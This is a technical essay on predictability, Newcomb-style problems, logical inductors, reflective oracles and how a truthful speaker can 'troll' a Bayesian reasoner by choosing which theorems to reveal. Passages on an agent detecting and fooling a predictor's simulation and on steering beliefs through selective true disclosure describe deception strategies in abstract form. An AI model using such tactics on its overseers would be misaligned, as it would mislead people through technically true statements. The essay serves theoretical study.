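In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven's argument needs an unstated premise. A failure to predict someone is only interesting if the predictor had enough time to finish its calculation. The time it needs depends on how much calculating the other person (the "avoider") does, and the time the avoider needs depends in turn on the predictor. For Scriven's argument to work, there must be an amount of calculation for each that lets both finish, which Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise.

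Suppose the predictor and the avoider each simulate the other's whole calculation and then need ten more steps. If the predictor has p steps available and the avoider has a, both can finish only if p ≥ a + 10 and a ≥ p + 10, which is impossible. If the predictor has 1,010 steps and the avoider has 1,000, the avoider can't discover the prediction in time, and the prediction comes true. If the avoider has 1,020 steps instead, the predictor can't finish and has to guess.

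Shortcuts can't let each side finish with less effort than the other, because the two sides can't both finish. A predictor that calculates without error from true information can reach only a true prediction, but an avoider who also finished would make that prediction false. Lewis and Richardson conclude that Scriven's argument refutes its own hidden premise.

They accept that for every predictor there is some avoider who can defeat it. For every avoider, there is also some predictor who can predict them. Scriven wanted a single avoider whom no predictor could predict, but the first claim doesn't imply that one exists.

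Scriven could get this result by supposing that the avoider can calculate for as long as it takes. But then the predictor could have unlimited time too. If either one finished, the other could eventually finish as well, so both would have to calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson don't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

Their reply works only while the forecast is secret. If the predictor announces it, the avoider barely has to calculate anything, and extra computing power doesn't help the predictor, because any forecast it announced would be wrong. Rummens and Cuypers distinguish prediction by an observer outside the universe from "embedded" prediction by a part of that universe. Only an embedded predictor has this problem, because an outside observer's forecast never reaches anyone who could react to it.

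Secrecy can't protect a logical inductor, because its prices are computable. The program that does the opposite of the inductor's forecast has enough time to compute those prices, so it wins Lewis and Richardson's race every day.

### Taking both boxes

Extra computing power can also hurt the side that has it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

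| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Gary Drescher described a version called Agent Simulates Predictor. The predictor is too weak to run the agent's code in full, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions. The agent can run the predictor's entire calculation and learn what is in the closed box. Whatever the box contains, taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.

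The predictor can predict this without following the agent's reasoning in detail. It only has to determine that the agent will compute the forecast and take both boxes whatever the forecast is. The predictor therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that couldn't compute the forecast, and that the predictor predicted would take one box, would get $1 million.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* formalizes the problem by having both sides search for proofs. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. One side searches all proofs from Peano arithmetic. The other searches only proofs up to a fixed length, but uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which imply that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true.

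An agent with stronger axioms than the predictor can prove that the predictor will be right, even though it can't run through the predictor's search. It then proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box and gets the money.

If the agent instead has more computing power than the predictor, it can check the predictor's entire search. If the closed box is full, the agent will prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and if it is empty, the agent will prove that taking both yields $1,000. The agent takes both boxes in either case, and the predictor quickly proves this and leaves the closed box empty.

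A comment on the post points out that the agent in this second arrangement can't prove the predictor's axioms consistent, so it may have no reason to trust the predictor. But the agent also proves that taking one box would yield nothing, and never proves that it would yield a million. This resembles the mistake in the 5-and-10 problem.

The player with more computing power can also lose when it is the one predicting. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which a human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player is paid their own number, and otherwise neither gets anything. The program can simulate the human perfectly. A human who knows this writes 9, and the program foresees the 9 and writes 1, its best reply. The human has used the program's correct forecast to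 take nine-tenths of the money. If the human wrote 10, the program would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0.

### A weaker predictor with the agent's source code

Demski has argued that a logical inductor could correctly predict an agent with much more computing power if it has the agent's source code. It could learn from closely similar problems that it works out by calculation, such as ones in which the agent has less time to think. A logical inductor can assign a high probability to a theorem long before the theorem is proved, and in the same way it might predict the agent correctly before the two first interact.

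In that case, even a slow predictor can follow the first part of the agent's deliberation. If the agent decides early to take only one box, before it has computed the forecast, the predictor can detect this and fill the box. Demski suggests that an agent could learn the value of deciding early by practising on small, randomly chosen problems.

A much stronger agent could do the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts, but it would usually have no reason to, so this possibility doesn't show that every weak predictor is unreliable. Such an agent would get $1,001,000 whenever the predictor expected it to take one box, but nothing whenever the predictor expected it to take both. If the forecasts were evenly split, it would average $500,500, about half of what a predictable one-boxer gets.

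It is harder to explain how the agent would know, before the first round, that the predictor is reliable. The agent would learn this over repeated rounds. If the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, taking one box costs the agent $1,000 today and brings $1,000,000 tomorrow, which is worthwhile unless the agent values tomorrow's money at less than a thousandth of today's. But if both know which round is the last, a predictor that reads the agent's source code may foresee that the agent will take both boxes in that round. Taking one box in the second-to-last round then can't earn the agent a full box in the last, so it takes both in that round too, and the same reasoning can extend back to the first round.

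Another proposal is to let an early stage of the agent's own inductor choose the policy. Suppose that after a short run, the inductor can't yet compute the forecast but assigns a 99 per cent probability to the forecast matching the agent's choice. Taking one box has an expected value of $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. The agent therefore adopts the policy of taking one box and keeps to it even after a longer run reveals the forecast.

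*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes this approach but calls it "just a dirty trick". The approach works only if the agent stops after the inductor's beliefs have become reasonably good but before the inductor has computed the forecast. *Predictable Exploration* leaves open how early a stage the agent should trust.

### Fooling a simulation

The agent would do best by taking both boxes when the predictor expected it to take only one. Appel's *Doubts about Updatelessness* shows how a strong agent could do something similar in another game. A predictor looks at a distant binary digit of a constant such as pi. If the digit is 0, it asks the agent for $1. If the digit is 1, it pays the agent $2, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid if the digit had been 0.

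The predictor makes this prediction by simulating the agent and altering the agent's calculations so that the digit comes out as 0. But a strong agent may calculate the digit in many obscure ways, and the predictor may miss some of them. If the predictor asks for a dollar but the agent's own calculation gives 1, the agent can infer that it is in the simulation. The simulated agent then pays an imaginary dollar, and the real agent collects $2. If the calculation gives 0, the request is real and the agent refuses.

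This agent never pays a real dollar but still collects whenever the digit is 1. To avoid being fooled, the predictor would have to alter every calculation connected to the digit, and Appel argues that these connections extend to all of mathematics. Appel concludes that such problems are mostly about controlling the computation the predictor runs.

### Matching pennies against a stronger inductor

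*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, also by Appel, considers two logical inductors of very different strength that play matching pennies against each other every day. Each player chooses heads or tails. The stronger one wins if the choices match, and the weaker one wins if they differ. The stronger player can predict by simulation which option its opponent will rate more highly, but it can't tell when the opponent will explore.

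Suppose the weaker player gets 1 point when the two choices differ, 0.1 when both are heads, and 0 when both are tails. If neither player could predict the other, both would randomise at roughly even odds, and the weaker player would average about 0.53 points a day.

Against this opponent, the weaker player earns only 0.1 by choosing heads, because the opponent foresees it. It earns 0 by choosing tails deliberately, but 1 by choosing tails while exploring, because the opponent expected heads. When the weaker player's forecast of what tails will earn is below 0.1, it plays tails only to explore, earns 1 each time, and raises its forecast. When the forecast is above 0.1, it plays tails deliberately, the opponent matches it, and the forecast falls.

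The forecast for tails therefore stays close to 0.1, so about one in ten of the player's tails are successful experiments. If the player experiments less and less often, it plays heads almost every day and averages about 0.1 points. Flipping a coin that the opponent couldn't predict would have guaranteed it at least 0.5, but a stronger inductor can compute all of its choices except the experiments.

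### Inductors of similar strength

Appel's main result is that logical inductors of similar strength end up playing a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a traffic light privately signals each driver to go or stop. The light's pattern is a correlated equilibrium if no driver could gain by disobeying, given what their own signal reveals about the others. In a Nash equilibrium, the players instead choose independently, and each plays a best response to the others' strategies.

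In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver gets 1 point for going straight while the other swerves, 0 for swerving, and −9 for a crash. Swerving is a best response whenever the chance that the other driver goes straight is at least 10 per cent.

The proof adapts one by Foster and Vohra about calibrated forecasters. Suppose one driver swerves on some days when it predicts a 20 per cent chance that the other will go straight, and on others when it predicts a 95 per cent chance. If its forecasts are calibrated, the other driver goes straight on about 20 per cent of the first group of days and 95 per cent of the second. Over all the days on which the first driver swerved, the overall rate is therefore above the 10 per cent needed to make swerving a best response to what the other driver did. The same holds for every action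 and every player, which is what a correlated equilibrium requires. The daily outcomes may never settle into fixed proportions, but any proportions that they keep returning to form a correlated equilibrium.

Appel sketches how this might happen without a traffic light. One inductor starts with a rich trader that makes swerving look bad on even days, and the other starts with a trader that does the same on odd days. Each driver learns to swerve on the days when the other goes straight. This continues after both traders have run out of money, because a driver who tries going straight on the wrong day crashes. Each driver gets half a point a day on average. No Nash equilibrium of the single game produces outcomes in these proportions, because in each equilibrium either the same driver always swerves or both drivers randomise independently.

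The theorem assumes what Appel calls "no subjective dependencies", meaning that in the long run a player's forecast of the others' moves does not depend on its own move. The assumption fails in the matching pennies game, because the weaker inductor assigns about a 90 per cent probability to its opponent choosing tails if it plays tails itself, and almost zero if it plays heads.

Similar strength alone doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds. A commenter asked whether anyone could prove it in a non-trivial case, such as two identical players, and the post doesn't contain a proof. The assumption seems doubtful for identical players, because each player's move is strong evidence about the other's.

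### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's theory of bounded rationality doesn't need this assumption, because its agents don't forecast the other players. They test hypotheses that each consist of a recommended action and a promised reward.

Oesterheld and colleagues start from a problem in which an agent in effect plays against a prediction of itself. Option A pays 50 cents. Option B pays a dollar if the agent's program chooses A on this problem, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew all the consequences of its own code would contradict itself, because the option it knew it would choose would always pay less than the other. Their agent learns to take A almost every day, because the hypothesis "take A and get 50 cents" is always correct and B pays nothing whenever the agent takes it.

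The agent decides by holding an auction among its hypotheses. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays an amount equal to the reward it promised, and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, though each receives a small allowance that lets it bid again.

Running this auction takes slightly more time than running the hypotheses. Except in trivial cases, an agent that considers every hypothesis that runs within a certain time limit can't run within that limit itself, though multiplying the limit by any factor that grows without bound, however slowly, gives it enough time. Two agents with the same limit for their hypotheses therefore can't each consider the other. This is Lewis and Richardson's race again, but an agent can be behind by a small factor and still meet the theory's standard of rationality.

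When two such agents play each other, a wide range of results is possible. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that each player's long-run average payoff is at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee with a single fixed action. They also prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than this, some pair of these agents comes arbitrarily close to it.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, a player who always defects can guarantee 1 point a round. Mutual cooperation gives both players 2, so two of these agents can learn to cooperate. An agent may reject the hypothesis "defect and get more than 2" if its tests happen to fall on rounds in which the opponent defects too. An opponent who can foresee the tests could deliberately defect on those rounds, like the supplier who sabotages only experimental orders.

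The guarantee gives no protection in matching pennies, where no fixed action guarantees anything, so the theory allows one player to lose in almost every round. The paper leaves open whether the agents' average play approaches a Nash or correlated equilibrium, but it shows that they learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

### Equal players and a shared oracle

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) examines how two equally powerful programs could predict each other. If both play matching pennies by running the other's code, neither ever finishes. If each could predict the other's move, there would be no consistent outcome, because one player would always do better by switching.

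They give both programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions a program may be unable to work out. A program can query whether some machine M has more than a probability p of outputting 1, even if M uses the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, and may answer at random if it is exactly p. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed point argument to prove that such a "reflective" oracle exists.

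Suppose a program asks an oracle whether its own chance of going left is more than 0.8, then goes right if the answer is yes and left if it is no. If the chance were above 0.8, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would never go left. If it were below 0.8, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always go left. Both cases are contradictory, so the oracle must answer yes at random with probability 0.2, which makes the program go left with probability exactly 0.8. With a logical inductor, a similar program's outputs may instead come in long runs.

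An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Write u₀ and u₁ for their expected payoffs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent constructs a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2

and asks the oracle whether this is more than one half. With payoffs of 0.3 and 0.7, the probability is 0.7, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the better action. When the payoffs are equal, the oracle's random answer decides.

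Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, each plays heads half the time, and neither can predict which side the other will play. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. In Chicken, one oracle makes the first driver always go straight, and another makes the second driver do so. Whoever picked the oracle would therefore determine what both drivers do, even though all the oracle's answers would be correct.

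### Learning to predict equal opponents

These agents know the game and each other's code. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) instead studies players who start out uncertain about their opponents. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players in a repeated game eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each gives a positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others will actually do.

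It is hard to find a set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about which of them the opponent is using. A small example is the set of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperate up to some round and then defect, or defect forever once anyone has defected. A player who expects the opponent to stop cooperating in round 20 does best to stop in round 19, and that strategy is also in the set. Several theorems suggested that finding larger sets with this property was hopeless.

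Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem by using the set of all strategies that a program with access to a reflective oracle can follow. This set includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the whole set. Players who hold such beliefs approach a Nash equilibrium in any repeated game with computable payoffs. If they don't know the game, they can still approach an equilibrium by Thompson sampling, which means repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting for a while as if it were true.

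An older impossibility theorem by John Nachbar assumed that every randomising strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart that always picks one of its reasonably likely actions. The set built by Wyeth and colleagues violates this assumption because it includes a strategy that, in round n, does the opposite of what the nth program would do. Every deterministic strategy in the set is one of these programs, so each disagrees with that strategy in some round. Nachbar's theorem therefore doesn't rule out prediction in this set, even though doing the opposite of a program is an old way to defeat predictors.

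Dean Foster and Peyton Young gave another reason for pessimism. Rational players randomise in matching pennies only if both options look equally good, and a tiny random change to the payoffs breaks the tie. The new construction avoids this problem because the payoffs can't change by arbitrary amounts and the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the options exactly equal.

Some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", meaning that a program can approximate their answers more and more closely, though nobody can tell how close the current approximation is. This brings the results somewhat closer to real computers. But all the players must use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues write that this assumption is hard to justify. They suggest that it may suit members of a common culture, or parts of a single mind. It doesn't seem to suit an agent trying to manipulate a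 predictor, because that agent would have good reason to use a different oracle.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses reflective oracles, but its agents predict their own actions along with everything else. This matters when two copies of an agent play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents treat the other player's move as fixed, so they defect. An agent that predicts itself may notice that its copy tends to do what it does. It then treats its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too, and expects 2 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Appel's theorem assumes that agents do not reason this way.

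Meulemans and colleagues argue that such beliefs arise naturally in agents that favour simple explanations. A world with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so it starts with a higher probability. They also prove that their agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is approximately the best one given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs have to fit what the agents observe, but the agents may never observe what would happen if they acted differently. An agent could therefore remain wrong about an action it never takes, as in the 5-and-10 problem.

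## A truthful speaker who chooses which theorems to reveal

A speaker can also influence a predictor without reacting to its forecasts, by choosing which theorems to reveal and in what order. Everything the speaker reveals is true and comes with a proof. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant found that such a speaker can still push some predictors' beliefs up and down at will, which Demski called "trolling".

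The listeners are Bayesian. Each starts with a fixed set of probabilities and conditions on every new theorem it sees, which means it discards the possibilities the theorem excludes and rescales the rest. Suppose a program can compute a listener's probabilities exactly, and that they obey the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". The listener may still be unsure of a theorem it hasn't seen. It gives a sentence probability 0 only if the theorems it has seen rule that sentence out by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone.

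### Halving the odds with a true theorem

Let x be an open sentence, one that the listener has seen neither proved nor disproved. The speaker wants to make x look less likely, so it needs a theorem t that the listener would consider at most 50% likely given x.

Such a theorem always exists. If it didn't, the listener would give every theorem a probability above one half, assuming x. It would also give every refutable sentence a probability below one half, because the negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem. One could then write a sorting program that computes the listener's probability for any sentence, assuming x, and outputs "provable" if that probability is above one half and "refutable" if not. The sorter would be right about every sentence that arithmetic proves or refutes.

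No program can do this. Suppose a second program gives the sorter the sentence "this program outputs 1", then outputs 0 if the answer is "provable" and 1 if the answer is "refutable". We can prove the second program's output in arithmetic by following its computation step by step, so the sorter's answer is wrong in both cases. The left-or-right program defeated each day's forecast in the same way.

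Having found t, the speaker reveals "x implies t". This is a theorem because t is. It excludes only the possibility that x is true and t is false:

| | t is true | t is false |
|---|---|---|
| x is true | still possible | excluded |
| x is false | still possible | still possible |

Writing P(t | x) for the probability of t assuming x, the new odds of x are

P(x and t) / P(not x) = P(t | x) × P(x) / P(not x).

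Since P(t | x) is at most one half, the odds fall by at least half.

The axiom of choice, a standard axiom of set theory, implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Mathematicians who find this hard to believe may likewise come to doubt the axiom. In the speaker's case, however, the consequence t is itself a theorem, and the speaker doesn't say so.

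Suppose the listener gives x and t a probability of 1/2 each and treats them as independent, so each of the four cells of the table starts at 1/4. Revealing "x implies t" removes the cell where x is true and t is false, and the probability of x falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the speaker then revealed t, only the left-hand column would remain, and the probability of x would return to 1/2. The speaker misleads the listener by revealing only the weaker theorem "x implies t" when it could have revealed t.

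The speaker can then repeat the trick. A program can still compute the listener's probabilities after conditioning, so there is another suitable theorem each time. If every such theorem has a probability of exactly one half assuming x, a listener who starts out 80 per cent sure of x ends up as follows:

| Implications revealed | Odds of x | Probability of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
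| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 1 to 256 | 0.4% |

To push x back up, the speaker does the same to "not x": it finds a theorem t that has a probability of at most one half assuming "not x", and reveals "not x implies t". This at least halves the odds of "not x", so it at least doubles the odds of x. If each theorem exactly doubles them, twenty theorems would raise the odds of x from 1:256 to 4,096:1, a probability of 99.98 per cent. If arithmetic neither proves nor disproves x, the speaker can keep pushing the listener's belief down and up forever, so that it never converges.

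The trick also works on sentences that can be proved or disproved in arithmetic. If x is provable, the speaker can keep the listener's probability for x near 0 until the proof appears.

This speaker must be able to compute the listener's probabilities. It finds each t by going through the theorems one at a time and checking how each would change those probabilities. The search always ends, but it may take a long time.

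A listener could instead condition on the fact that a sentence is provable, which is slightly more information than the sentence alone. *An Untrollable Mathematician* reports that this doesn't prevent trolling, because the speaker can drive down the probability of "arithmetic doesn't refute x". Such a listener believes that whatever arithmetic proves is true, so it can't give x a higher probability than that sentence, and the probability of x falls too.

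### Knowing the speaker's strategy

The obvious reply is that a listener should consider how the speaker chooses what to reveal. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a salesman selling a box that may contain a diamond. He must tell the truth but can withhold information. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds.

Suppose there are five such signs, each found independently on 80 per cent of boxes with diamonds and 20 per cent of empty ones. The salesman mentions only the stamp. A buyer who started at even odds and considers only the stamp puts the odds of a diamond at 4 to 1. But a buyer who knows that the salesman would have mentioned any other sign can infer that the other four are missing. Each missing sign divides the odds by four, so the odds of a diamond are 4 to 256, or 1 to 64.

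The salesman can no longer manipulate this buyer at will. One might hope that knowing the speaker's strategy would protect a listener in the same way, since hearing a theorem it already expected to hear would not change its beliefs.

Demski showed that this fails even against a very predictable speaker. The speaker lists all the theorems of arithmetic in a fixed order, t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, and reveals "x implies t₁", "x implies t₂" and so on. It doesn't look for theorems that the listener finds unlikely. After n of these statements, the odds of x have changed by a factor of

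P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x and t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x and t₁ and … and tₙ₋₁).

Each term in the product is the probability the listener gives to the next theorem, assuming x and the earlier theorems. The listener is safe only if the product stays above some positive number forever.

The product stays above some positive number only if the listener's remaining doubts shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Suppose the terms are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. By the 99th statement the listener is 99 per cent sure of the next theorem, but the product has fallen to 1/100 and continues towards zero. If the terms were 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, the product would never fall below one half.

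No listener of this kind can do that. Suppose the product fell towards 0.3 without ever going below it. At some point it would be below 0.4. After that, no further theorem could multiply it by less than 0.3/0.4, so the listener would have to give every remaining theorem a probability of at least 75 per cent, given x and the theorems so far. One could then use the listener's probabilities to sort provable sentences from refutable ones, which is impossible. The same argument rules out any other positive limit, so the product goes to 0, and so does the probability of x.

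A Bayesian listener can avoid this only by giving up one of the assumptions. It could use probabilities that no program can compute, or break the rules of probability. Learning patterns less well, so that it never became nearly certain of the next item in a perfectly regular sequence, wouldn't stop the speaker.

Demski had hoped that a speaker would need more computing power than its listener. In fact, this speaker needs only enough power to print theorems. It doesn't have to know anything about the listener, and the same list lowers the probability of x for every listener of this kind. (To swing the belief back and forth, the speaker does have to know when to switch.)

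A faster listener can protect itself by proving the theorems before the speaker reveals them, since a theorem it already knows can't change its beliefs. This fails if the listener chooses what to prove by guessing what the speaker will say next, because the speaker then still controls the order. A listener that proves its own theorems may also mislead itself by the order in which it proves them. This worried Demski more than a hostile speaker did, because nobody knew whether any order would let such a listener's beliefs converge.

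### A prior that limits the damage

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's way for a Bayesian listener to avoid trolling. The listener gives every sentence a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and imagines that a lottery produces the theorems it sees. The lottery builds an endless list by drawing sentences at random according to the weights. It discards any sentence that contradicts the list so far by the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and adds the others. The listener's probability for a sentence is the chance that it appears anywhere on the list.

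The lottery was an older idea of Demski's. Eisenstat added the idea of treating the order of the list as the order in which the listener sees theorems. When the speaker reveals its fifth sentence, the listener conditions on that sentence being fifth on the list, as well as on its being true. In effect, the listener keeps the list so far and continues the lottery from there.

As long as x is open, x might be the next sentence drawn, so its probability can't fall below its weight. The same is true of "not x", so the probability of x can't rise above 1 minus the weight of "not x". If both have a weight of 0.05, the listener's probability for x stays between 5 and 95 per cent until the speaker settles it.

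To see how this limits the speaker, suppose there are nine theorems, t₁ to t₉, and that x, the theorems and the negations of all ten sentences each have a weight of just under 0.05. All other sentences share the tiny remainder. The speaker reveals "x implies t₁", then "x implies t₂", and so on. Each implication counts against x only if the negation of that theorem comes up before x. The table compares the results with those for an ordinary Bayesian listener that treats x and the theorems as independent, each with probability one half.

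| Implications revealed | Lottery listener's probability for x | Ordinary listener's probability for x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 33% |
| 3 | 23% | 11% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.2% |

The lottery listener's beliefs also converge, whatever order the speaker chooses. Take a finite set of sentences that includes x and "not x" and carries all but 0.0005 of the weight. Since x and "not x" have a combined weight of 0.1, the chance that a sentence outside the set comes up before x is settled is at most 0.0005/0.1005, or about half a per cent. The sentences in the set can be labelled true or false in only finitely many ways, so the speaker eventually rules out every labelling it will ever rule out. After that, news about other sentences can change the probability of x by only about half a percentage point. A large enough set makes this figure as small as one likes.

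The limit of the listener's probabilities depends only on which sentences the speaker eventually reveals, not on their order. If the speaker eventually reveals every theorem of arithmetic, the listener ends up with a consistent probability distribution that gives each theorem probability 1.

However, the protection is very uneven. Since the weights add up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. If a sentence has a weight of one in a billion, the lower bound allows its probability to be that low. The listener can therefore give useful protection to only finitely many of the sentences "the program outputs an even number on day n", one for each n, even though they may all seem equally important.

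The listener also learns little from patterns. However regular the theorems it has seen, it expects the rest to be drawn at random from the same distribution. After a long run of theorems that favour x, it doesn't conclude that the speaker is selecting them for that reason, and it doesn't learn to trust a source that has always been right.

*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* tries to fix this by adding constraints to the lottery. A constraint is a program that reads a list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a set time. For example, one might reject any list that contains both "program A outputs sentence s" and "not s", which amounts to trusting program A. The algorithm picks constraints at random and drops any that reject the theorems seen so far, so the listener should gradually learn to rely on those that remain.

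The post acknowledges that it has no proof that this works. One problem is that a constraint can end up rejecting both a sentence and its negation, which forces the algorithm to drop the constraint. The listener may therefore expect a constraint that has always held to fail one day. According to the post, it is also hard to represent the belief that neither a sentence nor its negation will appear for a very long time, which is a reasonable belief about a hard conjecture.

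### Four properties that conflict

In 2020, Demski argued that the difficulty is more general. The argument considers a Bayesian listener with four properties:

- **Rich hypotheses:** For any list of sentences that a program can print, the listener gives some probability to the speaker producing that list.
- **Belief in honesty:** The listener is certain that anything the speaker will ever say is true.
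- **Minimal consistency:** The probabilities of a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- **Computability:** A program can compute the listener's beliefs.

Demski argued informally that no listener can have all four properties, and labelled the claim a theorem or conjecture. Suppose the speaker prints the theorems of arithmetic in a fixed order, and the listener initially gives this list a probability of one in a thousand. Each printed sentence eliminates other lists. The probability that, say, the next million sentences fit the list can't fall below one in a thousand, so after finitely many sentences the listener becomes more than 50 per cent sure of the whole list.

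At that point, the listener gives every theorem a probability above one half, because the speaker will state that theorem if the list is right, and whatever the speaker says is true. By minimal consistency, the listener gives every refutable sentence a probability below one half. Its beliefs would again separate provable sentences from refutable ones, which no program can do.

The listener might easily predict what the speaker will say next, but it has difficulty working out what the speaker's honesty implies, because that honesty covers everything the speaker will ever say. One reply was that the listener could use a weaker belief, such as "anything the speaker says in the next 1,000 days is true". It could learn this and still give correct answers to the questions the speaker will answer within that time. Demski agreed that this is workable but found it unsatisfying, because such a listener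 could never suspect that a speaker was perfectly honest.

Eisenstat's listener keeps the other three properties by giving up rich hypotheses. It assigns zero probability to a speaker who lists only theorems forever, because the random draw of sentences eventually includes some that arithmetic doesn't prove.

*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* responds to Demski with a more everyday case. Two political camps each have many news sources, and a reader doesn't know how reliable each source is. Both camps include some sources that report accurately but select what to report. A reader who comes to believe one camp will find most of its sources reliable and most of the other camp's unreliable. The reader therefore has to judge the news and the sources together, because each judgment depends on the other. If each of 30 sources is either reliable or not, there are about a billion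 combinations to consider. This difficulty differs from Demski's because a reader with enough time could check every combination.

### Prices that converge in any order

Demski originally wanted a Bayesian listener because it approves of how it will later change its mind. It seemed that if a listener's later beliefs were going to differ from its current conditional probabilities, the listener would want to rewrite itself to prevent this. Demski later concluded that this requirement is too strong, because a reasoner can trust its later beliefs without being able to work out in advance how it will respond to each proof. The self-trust theorem shows that logical inductors have this weaker kind of trust.

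Each new theorem changes how much traders can bet in a logical inductor, and the algorithm then finds new prices instead of conditioning the old ones on the theorem. On any given day, the prices of a sentence and its negation can add up to more than 1, which minimal consistency forbids. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence converges, whatever the order of the theorems. This holds even if the speaker chooses each theorem after seeing the prices, provided a program could make the choices, because the theorems still come from a computable deductive process.

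The proof uses a trader that buys low and sells high. Suppose the speaker could make the price of a sentence φ fall below 0.3 and rise above 0.7 infinitely often. The trader would buy a share each time the price was low and sell it when the price was high, making at least 40 cents per swing. After each sale, it keeps the profit whether φ is true or false. It can therefore make money even if the deductive process never settles φ, unlike the trader used against the paradoxical program, which had to wait for each sentence to be settled.

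Like that earlier trader, this one limits its risk by never holding more than one share, and its orders vary continuously with the price. Write H for the fraction of a share it already holds. It buys (1 − H) × B and sells H × S, where B rises steadily from 0 at a price of 0.4 to 1 at 0.3, and S rises steadily from 0 at 0.6 to 1 at 0.7. It therefore buys only below 0.4 and sells only above 0.6. The proof shows that its cash never falls below

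−0.5 + 0.1 × (total number of shares bought and sold).

The trader buys one share and sells one in each full swing, so after k swings it has at least 0.2k − 0.5 dollars, which grows without limit if the swings never stop. No efficient trader can do this against a logical inductor, so the price must eventually stop swinging between 0.3 and 0.7. The same argument works for any two levels, however close together, so the price converges.

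The speaker who trolled a Bayesian listener would therefore make this trader rich, and the trader's bets would increasingly hold the price steady. This works even if nobody can predict the speaker or understand why it chose a particular theorem.

### When and where the price settles

The convergence theorem doesn't limit the number of swings before the price settles, but we can calculate an upper limit for the published algorithm. Suppose the trader above is number 100 on the algorithm's list and waits until day 100 to start trading. Its copy with a budget of 1 dollar has a weight of 2^(−101). The whole pool gains less than 1 dollar, and the other copies together lose at most 2 dollars, so this copy's weighted gains are less than 3 dollars. Its unweighted gains are therefore less than 3 × 2^101 dollars, or about 8 × 10^30 dollars. At 20 cents a swing, the upper limit is about 4 × 10^31 swings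 between 0.3 and 0.7.

A speaker may be unable to cause nearly that many. But the limit is far too high to protect anyone who has to use the price after a hundred theorems, or even a million. The speaker might only need the price to be high on the day somebody makes a decision.

A speaker can also delay proofs. This works for a single theorem, but it can't work forever on a series of theorems that a fast program can write out. If the speaker eventually reveals every theorem, in whatever order, the inductor learns to price the theorems in such a series near 1 without waiting for their proofs. If the speaker never reveals them, or anything that implies them, traders who buy them at low prices are never sure of a profit, and the prices can stay low.

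If arithmetic neither proves nor refutes a sentence φ, its price can't settle at 0 or 1. Suppose the price fell towards 0, and a trader bought one share the first time it dropped below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader would spend at most a dollar and own more and more shares. Since φ stays true in some possible world, the possible value of those shares would grow without limit, and the trader would exploit the market. The same argument applied to "not φ" shows that the price can't settle at 1.

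The minimum price of a sentence φ depends on how complicated φ is. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the final price is at least C × 2^(−κ), where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ and C is a positive constant that the theorem doesn't specify. If κ is 100, the bound is less than C × 10^(−30). Complicated sentences therefore have very little protection against being priced near 0, as in Eisenstat's lottery.

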